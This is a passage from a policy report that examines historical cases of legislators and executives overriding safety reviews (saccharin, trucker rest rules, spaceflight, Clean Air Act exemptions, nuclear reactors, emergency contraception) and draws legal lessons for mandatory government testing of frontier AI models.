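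At first the evidence against saccharin grew stronger. By 1984 four independent tests had found cancer in rats, and Reason knew of no suitably designed test that had not found it. Toxicologists then worked out how the tumours formed. At high doses, saccharin makes tiny crystals form in rats' urine. The crystals injure the bladder lining, and repeated regrowth of damaged cells can lead to cancer. The researchers concluded that this process does not occur in people, because human urine has a different composition.

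The FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991. The National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, later removed saccharin from its list of carcinogens, according to Food Engineering, and Congress dropped the warning label in 2000.

The rat experiments correctly showed that saccharin caused cancer in rats, but the conclusion that it would do the same in people was wrong. Congress could not have known that in 1977. It had better reason to think the Delaney clause was too rigid, because the clause required the FDA to ban a substance before anyone understood how it caused cancer.

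### Truck drivers' rest

Federal rules bar truck drivers from driving after 60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 hours in eight. A driver can reset the count by taking at least 34 hours off, which is called a restart. Someone who worked 14 hours a day could reach 70 hours after five shifts, rest for 34 hours and start again six days after the first shift began. Repeating this schedule averages nearly 82 hours a week.

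The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, tightened the restart in July 2013. The break had to include two periods between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., and drivers could use a restart only once every seven days. A study of 106 drivers, published after the rule took effect, supported the two-night requirement. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the agency's administrator said two nights were safer for the small percentage of drivers who averaged up to 70 hours a week. Fleet Owner reports that trucking companies objected to the rule, saying it disrupted the sleep of drivers who normally worked at night and put more trucks on the road in the morning rush hour.

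Congress suspended both limits in December 2014 through section 133 of the fiscal 2015 spending act. The suspension would last until the transportation secretary delivered a new study showing whether the 2013 rule brought "a greater net benefit" than the old one for operations, safety, health and fatigue. Congress also specified much of the study's method and had the department's inspector general check the plan and the results.

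FMCSA's *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Restart Study Report to Congress* (2017) describes a study that followed 235 drivers from 95 companies through 3,287 restarts between March and September 2015. The drivers kept their normal schedules. Dashboard cameras recorded safety-critical events, such as crashes, swerves and hard braking, and wristbands measured sleep. Several times a day, the drivers took a three-minute reaction test on a smartphone, in which a very slow response counted as a lapse.

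| Average while on duty | One night in the restart | Two nights | More than two nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per day | 10.20 | 10.11 | 9.98 |
| Safety-critical events per 100 hours of driving | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Lapses per reaction test | 2.97 | 2.90 | 3.08 |
| Hours of sleep per day | 6.48 | 6.59 | 6.59 |

The differences in safety-critical events were too small to distinguish from chance, and limiting restarts to one every 168 hours had no detectable effect on these events either. FMCSA concluded that the study had not conclusively shown a net benefit, and the inspector general agreed. Congress had already made the suspension permanent in that case, so the 2013 limits never returned, as CCJ confirmed.

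Safety campaigners called the study "junk science" and "set up for failure", according to Fleet Owner. They had some reason to complain, because Section 133 treated a finding of no difference as a failure of the rule, whether the rule had no effect or the study could not detect it. Even Lane Kidd, who led an alliance of trucking companies, told Heavy Duty Trucking that Congress had "set the bar very high".

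The study's design also made a benefit hard to detect. FMCSA had expected the rule to help mainly the few drivers with the longest weeks, and an average across all drivers could hide an improvement among them. The researchers did not assign schedules at random, so if tired drivers chose longer breaks, those breaks would look less useful than they were. The agency acknowledged that observational studies like this one have trouble separating cause from effect.

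Still, the study had more than twice as many drivers as the earlier one and found no sign of a large safety benefit. FMCSA had to drop a rule that it could not show to be useful, although nobody had shown that dropping it was safe.

### Commercial spaceflight

In 2004, Congress barred the FAA, which licenses launches, from proposing rules to protect people aboard private spacecraft. The ban, which supporters call a "learning period", was set to last eight years, and no safety standard for those people existed when it began. Commercial passenger flights seemed close, and Congress wanted to see some of them before deciding what rules they needed, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Reauthorization Clears Congress, Extends Learning Period*.

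The flights came much later than expected, and Congress kept extending the ban. SpaceRef's *FAA Extends Safety Regulations “Learning Period” for Commercial Human Spaceflight* (2023) reports an extension in a stopgap spending law in autumn 2023. In May 2024 Congress added a few months in a broader FAA bill, which passed 387 to 26 in the House and 88 to 4 in the Senate, according to SpaceNews. That December it moved the expiry date to 1 January 2028 in the annual defence act. Each extension was part of a larger law, so the votes are weak evidence of support for the ban itself.

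Spaceflight companies must still tell passengers in writing about the risks and the vehicle's safety record, and warn them that the government has not certified it. The FAA can still regulate to protect people on the ground. But even when it knows that a design or practice endangers passengers, the FAA can restrict that design or practice only after it has seriously injured someone aboard or contributed to a dangerous event in flight.

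By 2023 the FAA wanted the ban to end. It told Congress that the country was "ready for the sunset of the moratorium", and it expected to need until about 2028 to finish a first set of rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, carried out an independent review required by Congress and also recommended letting the ban expire. RAND did not find that the ban had helped the industry develop voluntary safety standards, which companies had presented as a step towards regulation.

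The companies disagreed. An industry advisory committee wanted to wait until flights were routine, which it said "could take decades". A SpaceX executive argued that early rules could lock in immature designs and slow safety improvements. SpaceX also doubted that the FAA had enough staff for the work. The objections are serious, but the ban alone could not resolve the staffing problem, and RAND had paired its recommendation with a call for more resources.

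No passenger had died on an American commercial spaceflight by May 2025. The one fatal accident happened in 2014, when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo crashed on a test flight, killing one crew member and injuring another. It was the only catastrophic failure in 36 suborbital flights. The FAA could have issued rules in response but did not, and the accident investigators had not recommended any.

The other 15 flights went into orbit without a catastrophic failure, but that is too few to show that orbital flight is safe. If one flight in six failed, 15 successes in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. NASA's safety requirements may also have made these flights safer. NASA requires companies that carry its astronauts to show that the estimated risk of losing a crew is no more than 1 in 270, and SpaceX flies both NASA astronauts and private customers. The orbital record therefore doesn't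 show how safe spacecraft would be if nobody outside the company had examined them.

### Which overrides look right in hindsight?

Blocking the saccharin ban was the clearest success, because the ban would have removed a useful product to prevent a cancer risk that people did not face. The 737 MAX exemption also looks defensible so far, because Congress gave up one safety improvement but made others compulsory and let the FAA keep both aircraft out of service until it was satisfied.

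The truckers' rider is harder to judge, because the evidence does not show that suspending the rule caused crashes but cannot rule out harm to the drivers with the longest hours. The original ban on spaceflight safety rules is easier to defend than its latest extension, because in 2004 there was almost no experience on which to base a rule. Twenty years later, Congress extended the ban against the advice of both the regulator and the independent reviewer it had asked for.

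For AI, the most important difference between these cases is how much other review remained after Congress overrode a rule. An airliner exempt from one rule still had to pass hundreds of others, while a private spacecraft had no certification for passenger safety. A frontier model in the United States is in a similar position to the spacecraft. If Congress created a single mandatory evaluation for frontier models and then exempted a model from it, the developer's own tests might be the only check left before release.

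These four cases cannot show how often overrides go wrong. They are well-documented disputes chosen for comparison, and calculating a failure rate would require counting every override, including obscure ones in old budget acts. Four cases are also far too few. If one override in ten led to a disaster, a set of four would still include no disasters about two-thirds of the time.

Harm can also go unnoticed. A crash caused by a tired truck driver may look like any other crash, and a small rise in bladder cancer would be hard to trace to a sweetener. Two of the outcomes are still unknown, because the FAA certified the MAX 10 only in October 2026 and the ban on spaceflight rules runs until 2028.

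## What powers let a president, minister or agency head waive a safety review?

An official in the executive branch can sometimes override a safety rule with a signature, while Congress has to pass a bill. The official may use a waiver that the legislature wrote into the law, invoke emergency powers, take control of the evaluator, or leave the rule unenforced.

### Waivers written into the law: the Clean Air Act

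Many safety laws let an official lift a requirement. The head of the FAA, for instance, may exempt a company from many of the agency's rules if doing so is in the public interest. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act gives the president a similar power.

Under Section 112 of the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits industrial emissions of hazardous pollutants such as mercury and ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. EPA sets the limits after a technical review and public consultation. Paragraph (i)(4) lets the president exempt a plant for up to two years if he determines that the technology to meet the limit is not available and that the exemption is in the national security interests of the United States, according to EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information*. He can renew the exemption, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change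 Law's *EPA Invites Regulated Industries to Apply for Exemption*, and he must report it to Congress.

No president used this power in its first 55 years. In March 2025 EPA invited companies to request exemptions by email and gave them until the end of the month. Olalde (2026), in *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules*, reports that President Trump went on to exempt more than 180 facilities in 38 states and Puerto Rico. About 250,000 people live within a mile of them. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that is suing over the exemptions, lists the industries in *A Free Pass to Polluters*:

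| Industry | Share exempted in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Coal-fired power plants | one-third |
| Chemical manufacturers | one-quarter |
| Commercial sterilisers | nearly half |
| Primary copper smelters | one of two |
| Taconite (iron ore) processing | all |
| Coke ovens | all |

In July 2026 the president exempted about 20 more chemical plants from new limits on toxic air pollution, days before they had to start complying, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Trump Administration Hands Out Unlawful Air Pollution Exemptions to More Petrochemical Facilities* (2026). EPA had estimated that the limits would cut the cancer risk from toxic air near such plants by 96%. The White House justified the exemptions in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) by citing chemicals used in semiconductors, medical sterilisation and defence systems. The plants must still meet the older, weaker standards.

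The national security finding is at least arguable for some of these chemicals, but the finding that technology is unavailable is much harder to defend. In Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions*, an NRDC lawyer notes that some of the exempted coal plants and sterilisers had reported emissions low enough to comply already. In October 2025 EPA concluded that coke ovens would not face significant immediate difficulty in meeting their new limits. Six weeks later the president determined that the technology to meet them was not available. The lawyer is an advocate for one of the parties, but EPA reached its conclusion in a public rulemaking. The proclamations are little more than a page each and don't specify which technology is missing at which plant.

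Environmental groups have filed five lawsuits challenging the exemptions, starting with one over the coal plants in June 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*, the judge paused that case in September because EPA was planning to repeal the underlying standard, which would make the case pointless. The groups objected that the government could use such pauses to "perpetually dodge review", but in November the judge refused to restart the case. All five lawsuits were still pending in August 2026. An exemption lasts only two years, so a plant can get most of the benefit before a court decides whether the exemption was lawful.

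The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues that courts may not review the exemptions at all. The Clean Air Act lists the EPA decisions that people can challenge, and it does not mention presidential exemptions. Congress asked for a report on each exemption, and the department argues that this means Congress intended to do the checking itself. The department adds that a court cannot order a president to change a discretionary decision, and that suing EPA would not help because the exemptions take effect without any action by the agency.

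If a court does review the exemptions, the government wants it to check only whether the president made the two findings, not whether they are true. The groups would have to show that he acted *ultra vires*, or beyond his legal powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass". The NRDC lawyer replies that a president could then exempt any industry simply by writing that he had "determined" the right things.

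The government has good precedents, especially on court orders against a president. But if it wins on every point, a president will be able to ignore the conditions that Congress attached to the waiver.

### Emergency powers

Some emergency laws lower the standard of review without removing the reviewer. The FDA may ordinarily approve a medicine only on substantial evidence that it works, which usually means controlled trials. For an emergency use authorisation, the process has three steps:

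1. A cabinet secretary determines that a qualifying emergency or threat exists. Depending on its nature, this is the secretary for health, defence or homeland security.
2. The health secretary declares that the situation justifies emergency authorisations.
3. The FDA examines the product. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, and the agency must reasonably believe, from all the scientific evidence available, that the product may be effective. The known and potential benefits must outweigh the known and potential risks, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative.

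Officials used this procedure for several Covid-19 products in 2020. The words "may be effective" leave much more room for judgement than the ordinary standard. The law also commits these authorisations to the agency's discretion, which makes them very hard to challenge in court.

Other emergency laws give the president broader powers. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets him declare an emergency and does not define the term. The declaration gives him access to more than a hundred powers in other statutes, and he must name the ones he intends to use. The declaration lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner, but the president can veto the resolution, so Congress usually needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

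A president who declares an emergency gains only the powers that other statutes provide, not a general power to suspend laws. Courts have recently read two of those statutes narrowly. One is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign transactions in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat". In 2025 the president used it to impose tariffs on most of the world, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs.

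The other case began in May 2025, when the energy secretary ordered a 64-year-old coal plant in Michigan to stay open just before its planned retirement. He cited a risk of blackouts and growing demand from data centres. On 11 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that there was no emergency under the Federal Power Act. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote for a unanimous panel that the Act's emergency provision is "a narrow, last-resort backstop", according to CBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping west Michigan coal plant open*.

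The ruling left in place the national energy emergency that the president had declared on his first day in office. What a president can do depends on the facts and on what each law allows, as Ted Kelly, a lawyer for one of the groups that sued, told Grist in *A federal judge just told Trump there's no 'emergency'*. By the time of the ruling, the plant had already run for about 16 extra months at a cost of $259 million. It did not have to close immediately, because the government could still ask for a rehearing or go to the Supreme Court.

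State governors often have more direct power to waive reviews. Under California's Emergency Services Act, a governor who has proclaimed a state of emergency may suspend any regulatory statute if strict compliance would hinder the response. After fires destroyed thousands of buildings in Los Angeles in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom suspended environmental review and coastal permit requirements for people rebuilding in the same place at roughly the same size. The legislature can end a state of emergency by a resolution that the governor cannot veto.

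The California act lists cyberterrorism as an example of an emergency. If a state law required companies to test AI models before release, a governor could plausibly suspend the law during a large cyberattack so that defenders could get a new model immediately. The governor would still have to show that the testing was delaying the response.

The Bill of Rights of 1689 forbids British ministers from suspending a law on their own authority, but the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make emergency regulations that temporarily set aside other Acts of Parliament. The emergency must threaten serious damage to people, the environment or national security, and existing laws must be too slow or too weak to deal with it. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven days if Parliament does not approve them.

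### Control over the evaluator

A president who controls the evaluator may not need a waiver. Congress tried to prevent such control at dozens of agencies by putting a board in charge and letting the president remove its members only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935.

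The Court overruled that decision on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The president had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without claiming she had done anything wrong. The justices held, by six votes to three, that he could do so. They reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to remove anyone who exercises it for him. In their view, that power includes issuing binding rules, judging cases inside the agency and suing companies.

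The ruling directly covers only the FTC. But the president can probably now fire members of most similar commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that the president has also fired members of agencies that protect people from unsafe products. On the same day as the ruling, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history. The Court did not decide whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials whom an agency's leaders appoint, such as the scientist in charge of a testing programme.

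Under *Slaughter*, if Congress gives a commission power to block the release of an AI model, the president can almost certainly dismiss its members at will. Congress may have a better chance of protecting the members of a body from dismissal if it only tests models and publishes results, because such a body has much less power over companies. This is still uncertain because the justices declined to define the limits of executive power.

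Congress can still make an agency harder to capture. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present for a decision, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. Such rules would work well where the law forbids release without the agency's approval, because a deadlocked commission could not approve anything. They would have the opposite effect where approval is automatic unless the agency objects, because a developer could release its model while the commission was deadlocked.

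Appointments give the president further influence. The Senate must confirm the heads of most agencies, but the president can often fill a vacancy with an acting official for several months. Since February 2025 the White House has also reviewed important draft rules from agencies that used to issue them independently. The executive order that requires this review also binds those agencies to the legal views of the president and the attorney general, and lets the White House budget office adjust how they spend their money. The review covers rules rather than individual test results, so the White House could use it to weaken a testing standard but would need other means to change a particular finding.

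### Leaving the law unenforced

The simplest way to let a company skip a required test is not to enforce the requirement. No government can pursue every violation, so American courts give agencies wide discretion over which ones to pursue.

The leading case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), was about a missing safety review. Death row prisoners asked the FDA to intervene because states planned to execute them with drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The FDA refused. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. Congress can overcome that presumption by telling an agency when it must act. The Court left open whether judges could intervene if an agency abandoned its duties entirely.

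The TikTok ban shows how far a president can go in declining to enforce a law. A 2024 law barred American app stores from carrying the video app after 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but days later, on 20 January, the president told the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days, and he extended the order several times that year. Apple and Google put TikTok back in their stores after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be liable, although the ban was still law.

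Congress can guard against executive waivers by letting private people enforce a law. The NAACP, a civil rights group, has sued the AI company SpaceXAI under the Clean Air Act for running 69 gas turbines in Mississippi without permits. The state's environmental regulator had told the company that its temporary turbines did not need permits. The federal government joined the case on the company's side and asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that enforcement was the EPA's job.

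In October 2026, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the Clean Air Act lawsuit but refused to dismiss it, according to Planetizen's *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations* (2026). She wrote that Congress meant people to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the act. She has not yet decided whether the company broke the law.

### What courts can stop

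The main constitutional limit on a president who acts without a statute comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's authority is greatest when Congress has approved his action and weakest when he acts against its will. A president who waives a compulsory safety test without a waiver clause is in the weakest position.

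*Youngstown* is a much weaker constraint on a president who can cite a statute, as Trump can with the Clean Air Act. The argument then depends on what the statute means. Since *Slaughter*, *Youngstown* is also of little use against dismissals, because the Court now regards the power to remove officials as part of the president's own constitutional authority.

Agencies face a stricter test. In 1981 the federal road safety agency scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars, after concluding that manufacturers would fit automatic belts that people could detach and leave off. Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court sent the decision back, noting that the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags. It held that an agency must examine the relevant evidence and give a reasoned explanation when it repeals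 a rule, just as when it makes one.

An agency head who abolishes a testing requirement by rule would have to explain why the tests are no longer worth having. An agency head usually has to justify a waiver too, unless Congress has left the decision entirely to the agency's discretion. The president does not have to give such reasons, because the requirement comes from the Administrative Procedure Act and the Supreme Court has held that he is not an "agency" under that Act.

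California won a preliminary order against EPA in less than three months, while the lawsuits over the president's exemptions were still waiting for a ruling. In June 2026 the agency had reclassified four permissions for the state's vehicle-emission standards as "rules" so that Congress could cancel them. California argued that EPA had reversed its long-held position without explaining why. On 2 September the court ordered the agency to restore the permissions' old status, according to Mondaq's *Clearing The Air*. The order is not final, and the dispute concerned state powers rather than a safety test, but the case shows why an official might prefer to have the president sign a waiver.

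Judges are also reluctant to second-guess the government on national security. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict naval sonar exercises that they said would harm whales. The Navy had not completed a full environmental review. President George W. Bush had exempted the exercises from one law, and White House officials had declared an emergency to relax the review requirements under another. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged because it gave great weight to senior officers' view that the training was essential. It did not decide whether the exemption or the emergency declaration was valid.

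A government could make a similar argument about an AI model that its armed forces want. The argument would be less convincing for a chatbot sold to the public, and judges don't accept every claim of an emergency, as the coal plant and tariff rulings show. But much of the evidence about a model's military value would be secret, so opponents would struggle to contradict it.

### Why a missing test is harder to challenge than a ban

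If the Commerce Department forbids a company to release a model, the company immediately loses sales. That injury gives it standing, the right to bring a case. It can demand the department's reasons, challenge them under *State Farm* and ask the judge to lift the ban.

Suppose the department lets the company release the model without the required test. The company would have no reason to challenge the decision, and a member of the public who fears a cyberattack would have to show that she faces a concrete injury, that the missing test would be the cause, and that a court order would help. She may not be able to say who would attack her or when. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed a case by doctors who objected that the FDA had relaxed its safety conditions for an abortion pill. The doctors did not prescribe the pill, and the Court thought their predicted injuries were too speculative.

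People who live beside a chemical plant can show standing to challenge a safety waiver more easily than people challenging one for an AI model, because they breathe the air around the plant. Even so, the Justice Department disputes whether the groups challenging the Clean Air Act exemptions have standing for 25 of the plants. For an AI model, the best plaintiff might be a company that paid for the test and lost customers to a rival that didn't. If the law required publication of the results, someone who needed them might also be able to sue over the missing information, although the government contests that argument in the Clean Air Act cases too.

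Opponents of an untested release also have no findings to cite, and a slow lawsuit does more damage when they sue than when a company challenges a ban. A court can later allow a banned model to be sold, but it cannot recover a model's weights (the files that contain what the model learned) once a company has published them.

This imbalance gives officials a reason to err towards approval, since they can expect a lawsuit if they block a safe model but may never have to explain themselves in court if they let a dangerous one through without a test.

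### A law with no waiver clause

Suppose Congress forbids the release of any frontier model until CAISI has evaluated it. The law provides for fines, gives private people no right to sue and contains no waiver clause. A company wants to release a model next week, but CAISI needs two months to evaluate it, and the president sides with the company.

A president could not lawfully waive a safety test required by law if Congress had given him no power to do so. Under *Youngstown*, he would be acting directly against Congress's instructions. He also could not strike the requirement from the law, because the Supreme Court held in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998) that a president may not cancel part of a statute, even where Congress had tried to let him.

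An emergency declaration would probably not let a US president waive a safety review. The president would need another statute that allowed a domestic testing requirement to be set aside, and neither the National Emergencies Act nor the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does this. The president might try the Defense Production Act, which gives the power to direct industry for national defence, but an order to supply the armed forces would not obviously permit a release to the public.

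Control over CAISI would be much more useful to a president who wanted to avoid a safety review. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, and no law protects its director from dismissal. The president could have the department replace the director with someone willing to finish the evaluation in a day. If the law required CAISI only to "evaluate" the model, a superficial test might be enough. If the law required specific tests and a written finding that the model was safe, the new director would have to sign a finding that the centre's staff might contradict. A court could examine that finding if somebody had standing to challenge it.

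The president could also announce that the government would not collect the fines. Congress gave nobody else the right to enforce this law, so the company would probably be safe from fines while that president stayed in office. It would still be breaking the law, however, and a later administration could pursue it within the ordinary five-year limit for federal civil fines. A cautious company might refuse that risk, but Apple and Google took a similar one with TikTok.

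## What happened when executives overruled reviewers of reactors and medicines?

American executives have overruled technical reviewers since the early years of nuclear power. One of the first disputes concerned a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit.

### Fermi 1

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of firms led by the head of Detroit Edison, applied to build the reactor that became Fermi 1. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had to approve the project, was also responsible for promoting nuclear power. It relied on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, for safety advice.

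The company wanted a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, and planned to cool it with liquid sodium. The most similar reactor was a small experimental one in Idaho. In a well-designed reactor, the chain reaction slows as the core heats up, so the reactor partly regulates itself. In the Idaho reactor, the reaction could speed up instead, and in November 1955 part of the core melted during an experiment that lasted seconds.

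According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, the committee told the AEC on 6 June 1956 that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. It wanted proof that the Idaho instability could not occur in the new design and that the building would hold if the core melted. Members' confidence that the planned experiments would settle these questions ranged from 50% to about 95%.

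The AEC approved construction anyway, by three votes to one, and issued the permit on 4 August. Its staff expected the company to solve the problems while building the reactor, and the company would need a separate licence to run it. Commissioner Harold Vance conceded that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but he feared that waiting would delay an important programme. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had told Congress in June that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August.

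Rogers McCullough, who chaired the safety committee, did not think the AEC had overruled him. He told his colleagues that the AEC had tied the project to a larger research programme, and he called the result "temporarily a happy solution". Commissioner Thomas Murray cast the only no vote because the committee had not changed its view.

The public knew of the committee's doubts only because Murray had read its conclusions to a House subcommittee. The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the full letter. It sent a copy to Congress's atomic energy committee and asked it to keep the letter confidential, but the chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, had the copy returned.

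Anderson then drafted a bill to stop the AEC from disregarding its advisers in private. Congress enacted its main provisions in September 1957, in the same law that gave the nuclear industry government-backed accident insurance. The law made the safety committee a statutory body, required it to review every application for a power reactor, and made its reports public. Two months later, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957) reported on a test reactor in Ohio under the amended law. Congress did not give the committee a veto, so the AEC could still go against its advice, but could no longer do so in private.

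Three trade unions with members around Detroit and Toledo challenged the permit, and in 1960 an appeals court agreed that the AEC needed a firm safety finding before construction. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice William Brennan explained that the AEC's rules required two findings. Before construction, the AEC needed enough information for reasonable assurance that a reactor of that general type could run safely at the site. Before operation, it needed assurance that the final design was safe, and the unions would get another chance to object.

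Justice William Douglas dissented. "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant,'" he wrote. The company would have spent millions by the time of the second finding, and he thought the pressure to let it recover the money would be hard to resist.

The second check did take place, though his worry was reasonable. In a later letter, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote that several years of new data had removed its reservations. It cleared the reactor to run at one megawatt of heat, 0.5% of its planned full power.

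Fermi 1 started up in 1963. On 5 October 1966, while operators were raising its power, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium, and parts of two fuel assemblies melted. Nobody was hurt, and no dangerous amount of radioactivity escaped. Three years later, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was still reviewing preparations for a restart in its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969). The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

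The accident is only weak evidence that the committee was right in 1956. The committee had worried mainly about instability and containment, but a plate that engineers had added late in the design as a safety measure caused the accident. The committee had also approved operation by 1966. The member who came closest was the Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks, who warned in 1956 that new reactors produce surprises in "matters of apparently trivial detail" and that only a prototype would reveal them. A prototype might have revealed this problem, but only if it had included the same plate.

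### The reactor orders of 2025

In the 1970s Congress separated the AEC's two jobs, regulating reactor safety and developing reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in 1975, and the Energy Department later took over development. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed orders that let the department approve some new reactors itself.

Executive Order 14301 set a target of three test reactors reaching criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. In August 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy chose 11 projects from 10 companies, according to the department's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump's Directive*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license most reactors that the department controls, so the companies did not need a licence from it and avoided the committee report and public hearing that come with one.

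The legal basis for this route is open to argument. The 1974 law that created the NRC requires a licence for certain demonstration reactors, including those meant to show that a design is suitable for commercial use. The government treats the new reactors as tests. But the U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Celebrates Second Advanced Reactor Achieving Criticality* quotes the chief executive of one company, Valar Atomics, as saying that its reactor "was built to make power".

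The department also loosened its own safety rules. NPR reported in January 2026 that officials had rewritten more than a dozen internal orders and shared them with the companies before the public saw them. The new versions were hundreds of pages shorter, relaxed groundwater protections, and dropped the principle that operators must keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. The department said it was removing needless burdens without endangering anyone, and some radiation experts agree that the old principle made companies spend heavily on tiny reductions in dose. But outsiders could not test that argument before the rules changed.

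The programme beat its target. Five reactors had reached criticality by early August 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026).

| Reactor | Company | Site | Criticality in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | San Rafael Energy Lab, Utah | 18 June |
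| Unity | Deployable Energy | Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July |
| Groves | Oklo | Lockhart, Texas | 5 August |

Ward 250 was the first reactor the department authorised outside a national laboratory, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear developers race for Trump goal of 'criticality' before July 4 deadline*.

At least the first three of these were "zero-power" tests, in which the chain reaction keeps going but makes almost no heat. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Celebrates First Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026) claims that the Mark-0 test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". That overstates the result, because a test that makes almost no heat cannot show whether the cooling system would protect the core at full power. Fermi 1 had its accident three years after its first chain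 reaction.

The low power is also the best argument for the programme. A zero-power reactor builds up very little radioactive material, so an accident would do much less harm than one at a working power station. A full commercial review may be more than that risk warrants. The tests also produce data that any later reviewer will want.

A light review of a test reactor could lead to a lighter NRC review of the commercial version. The administration hopes the programme will lead quickly to commercial licensing, according to the Washington Examiner's *First reactor in Trump pilot program hits milestone*, and several companies expected to begin applying to the NRC in 2026. A companion order, Executive Order 14300, directs the NRC to create a faster route for designs the department has tested and not to revisit risks the department has already addressed.

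The same order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and enforces the deadline by capping the fees the agency can charge. It also cuts the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum its statute requires. The president could not abolish the committee by order, because Congress had written it into law after the dispute over Fermi 1.

No reviewer at the NRC had found these five reactors unsafe, since nobody had asked it to review them.

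### Emergency contraception

The health secretary, by contrast, blocked a product that the FDA's reviewers had cleared. Plan B is a pill that reduces the risk of pregnancy after unprotected sex. Judge Edward Korman recounts in *Tummino v. Hamburg* that the FDA approved it for prescription use in 1999 and in 2006 let women 18 and over buy it without a prescription. Its maker, Teva, later applied to sell a one-pill version to buyers of any age.

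In 2011 the FDA concluded that the pill was safe for sale without restrictions. On 7 December the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered the agency to reject the application. She argued that Teva had not supplied enough data on the youngest girls who could become pregnant, some only 11, and that these girls think and behave differently from older teenagers. President Obama defended her decision. Some of his usual opponents did too, including the anti-abortion group Susan B. Anthony List, according to The Washington Times (2013).

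Sebelius had the authority to decide because the law gives the health secretary the power to approve medicines, which the secretary delegates to the FDA. But she still needed adequate reasons. On 5 April 2013 Korman ruled that she lacked them and called her intervention "politically motivated" (Yeshua and Karst, 2013, *Federal Court Orders FDA to Approve OTC Emergency Contraception Without Restrictions*). According to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, he found her explanation so weak that it cast doubt on her good faith. He reasoned that a shortage of data on very young girls could not justify restricting the pill for nearly everyone else who might need it.

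Korman had no power to grant Teva's application, so he relied on a separate petition from women's health campaigners, who had been in court since 2005. The FDA had rejected that petition five days after Sebelius rejected Teva's application. In a later memorandum, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York found that her order had clearly prompted the FDA's refusal, although the agency had tried to present it as the result of an independent review.

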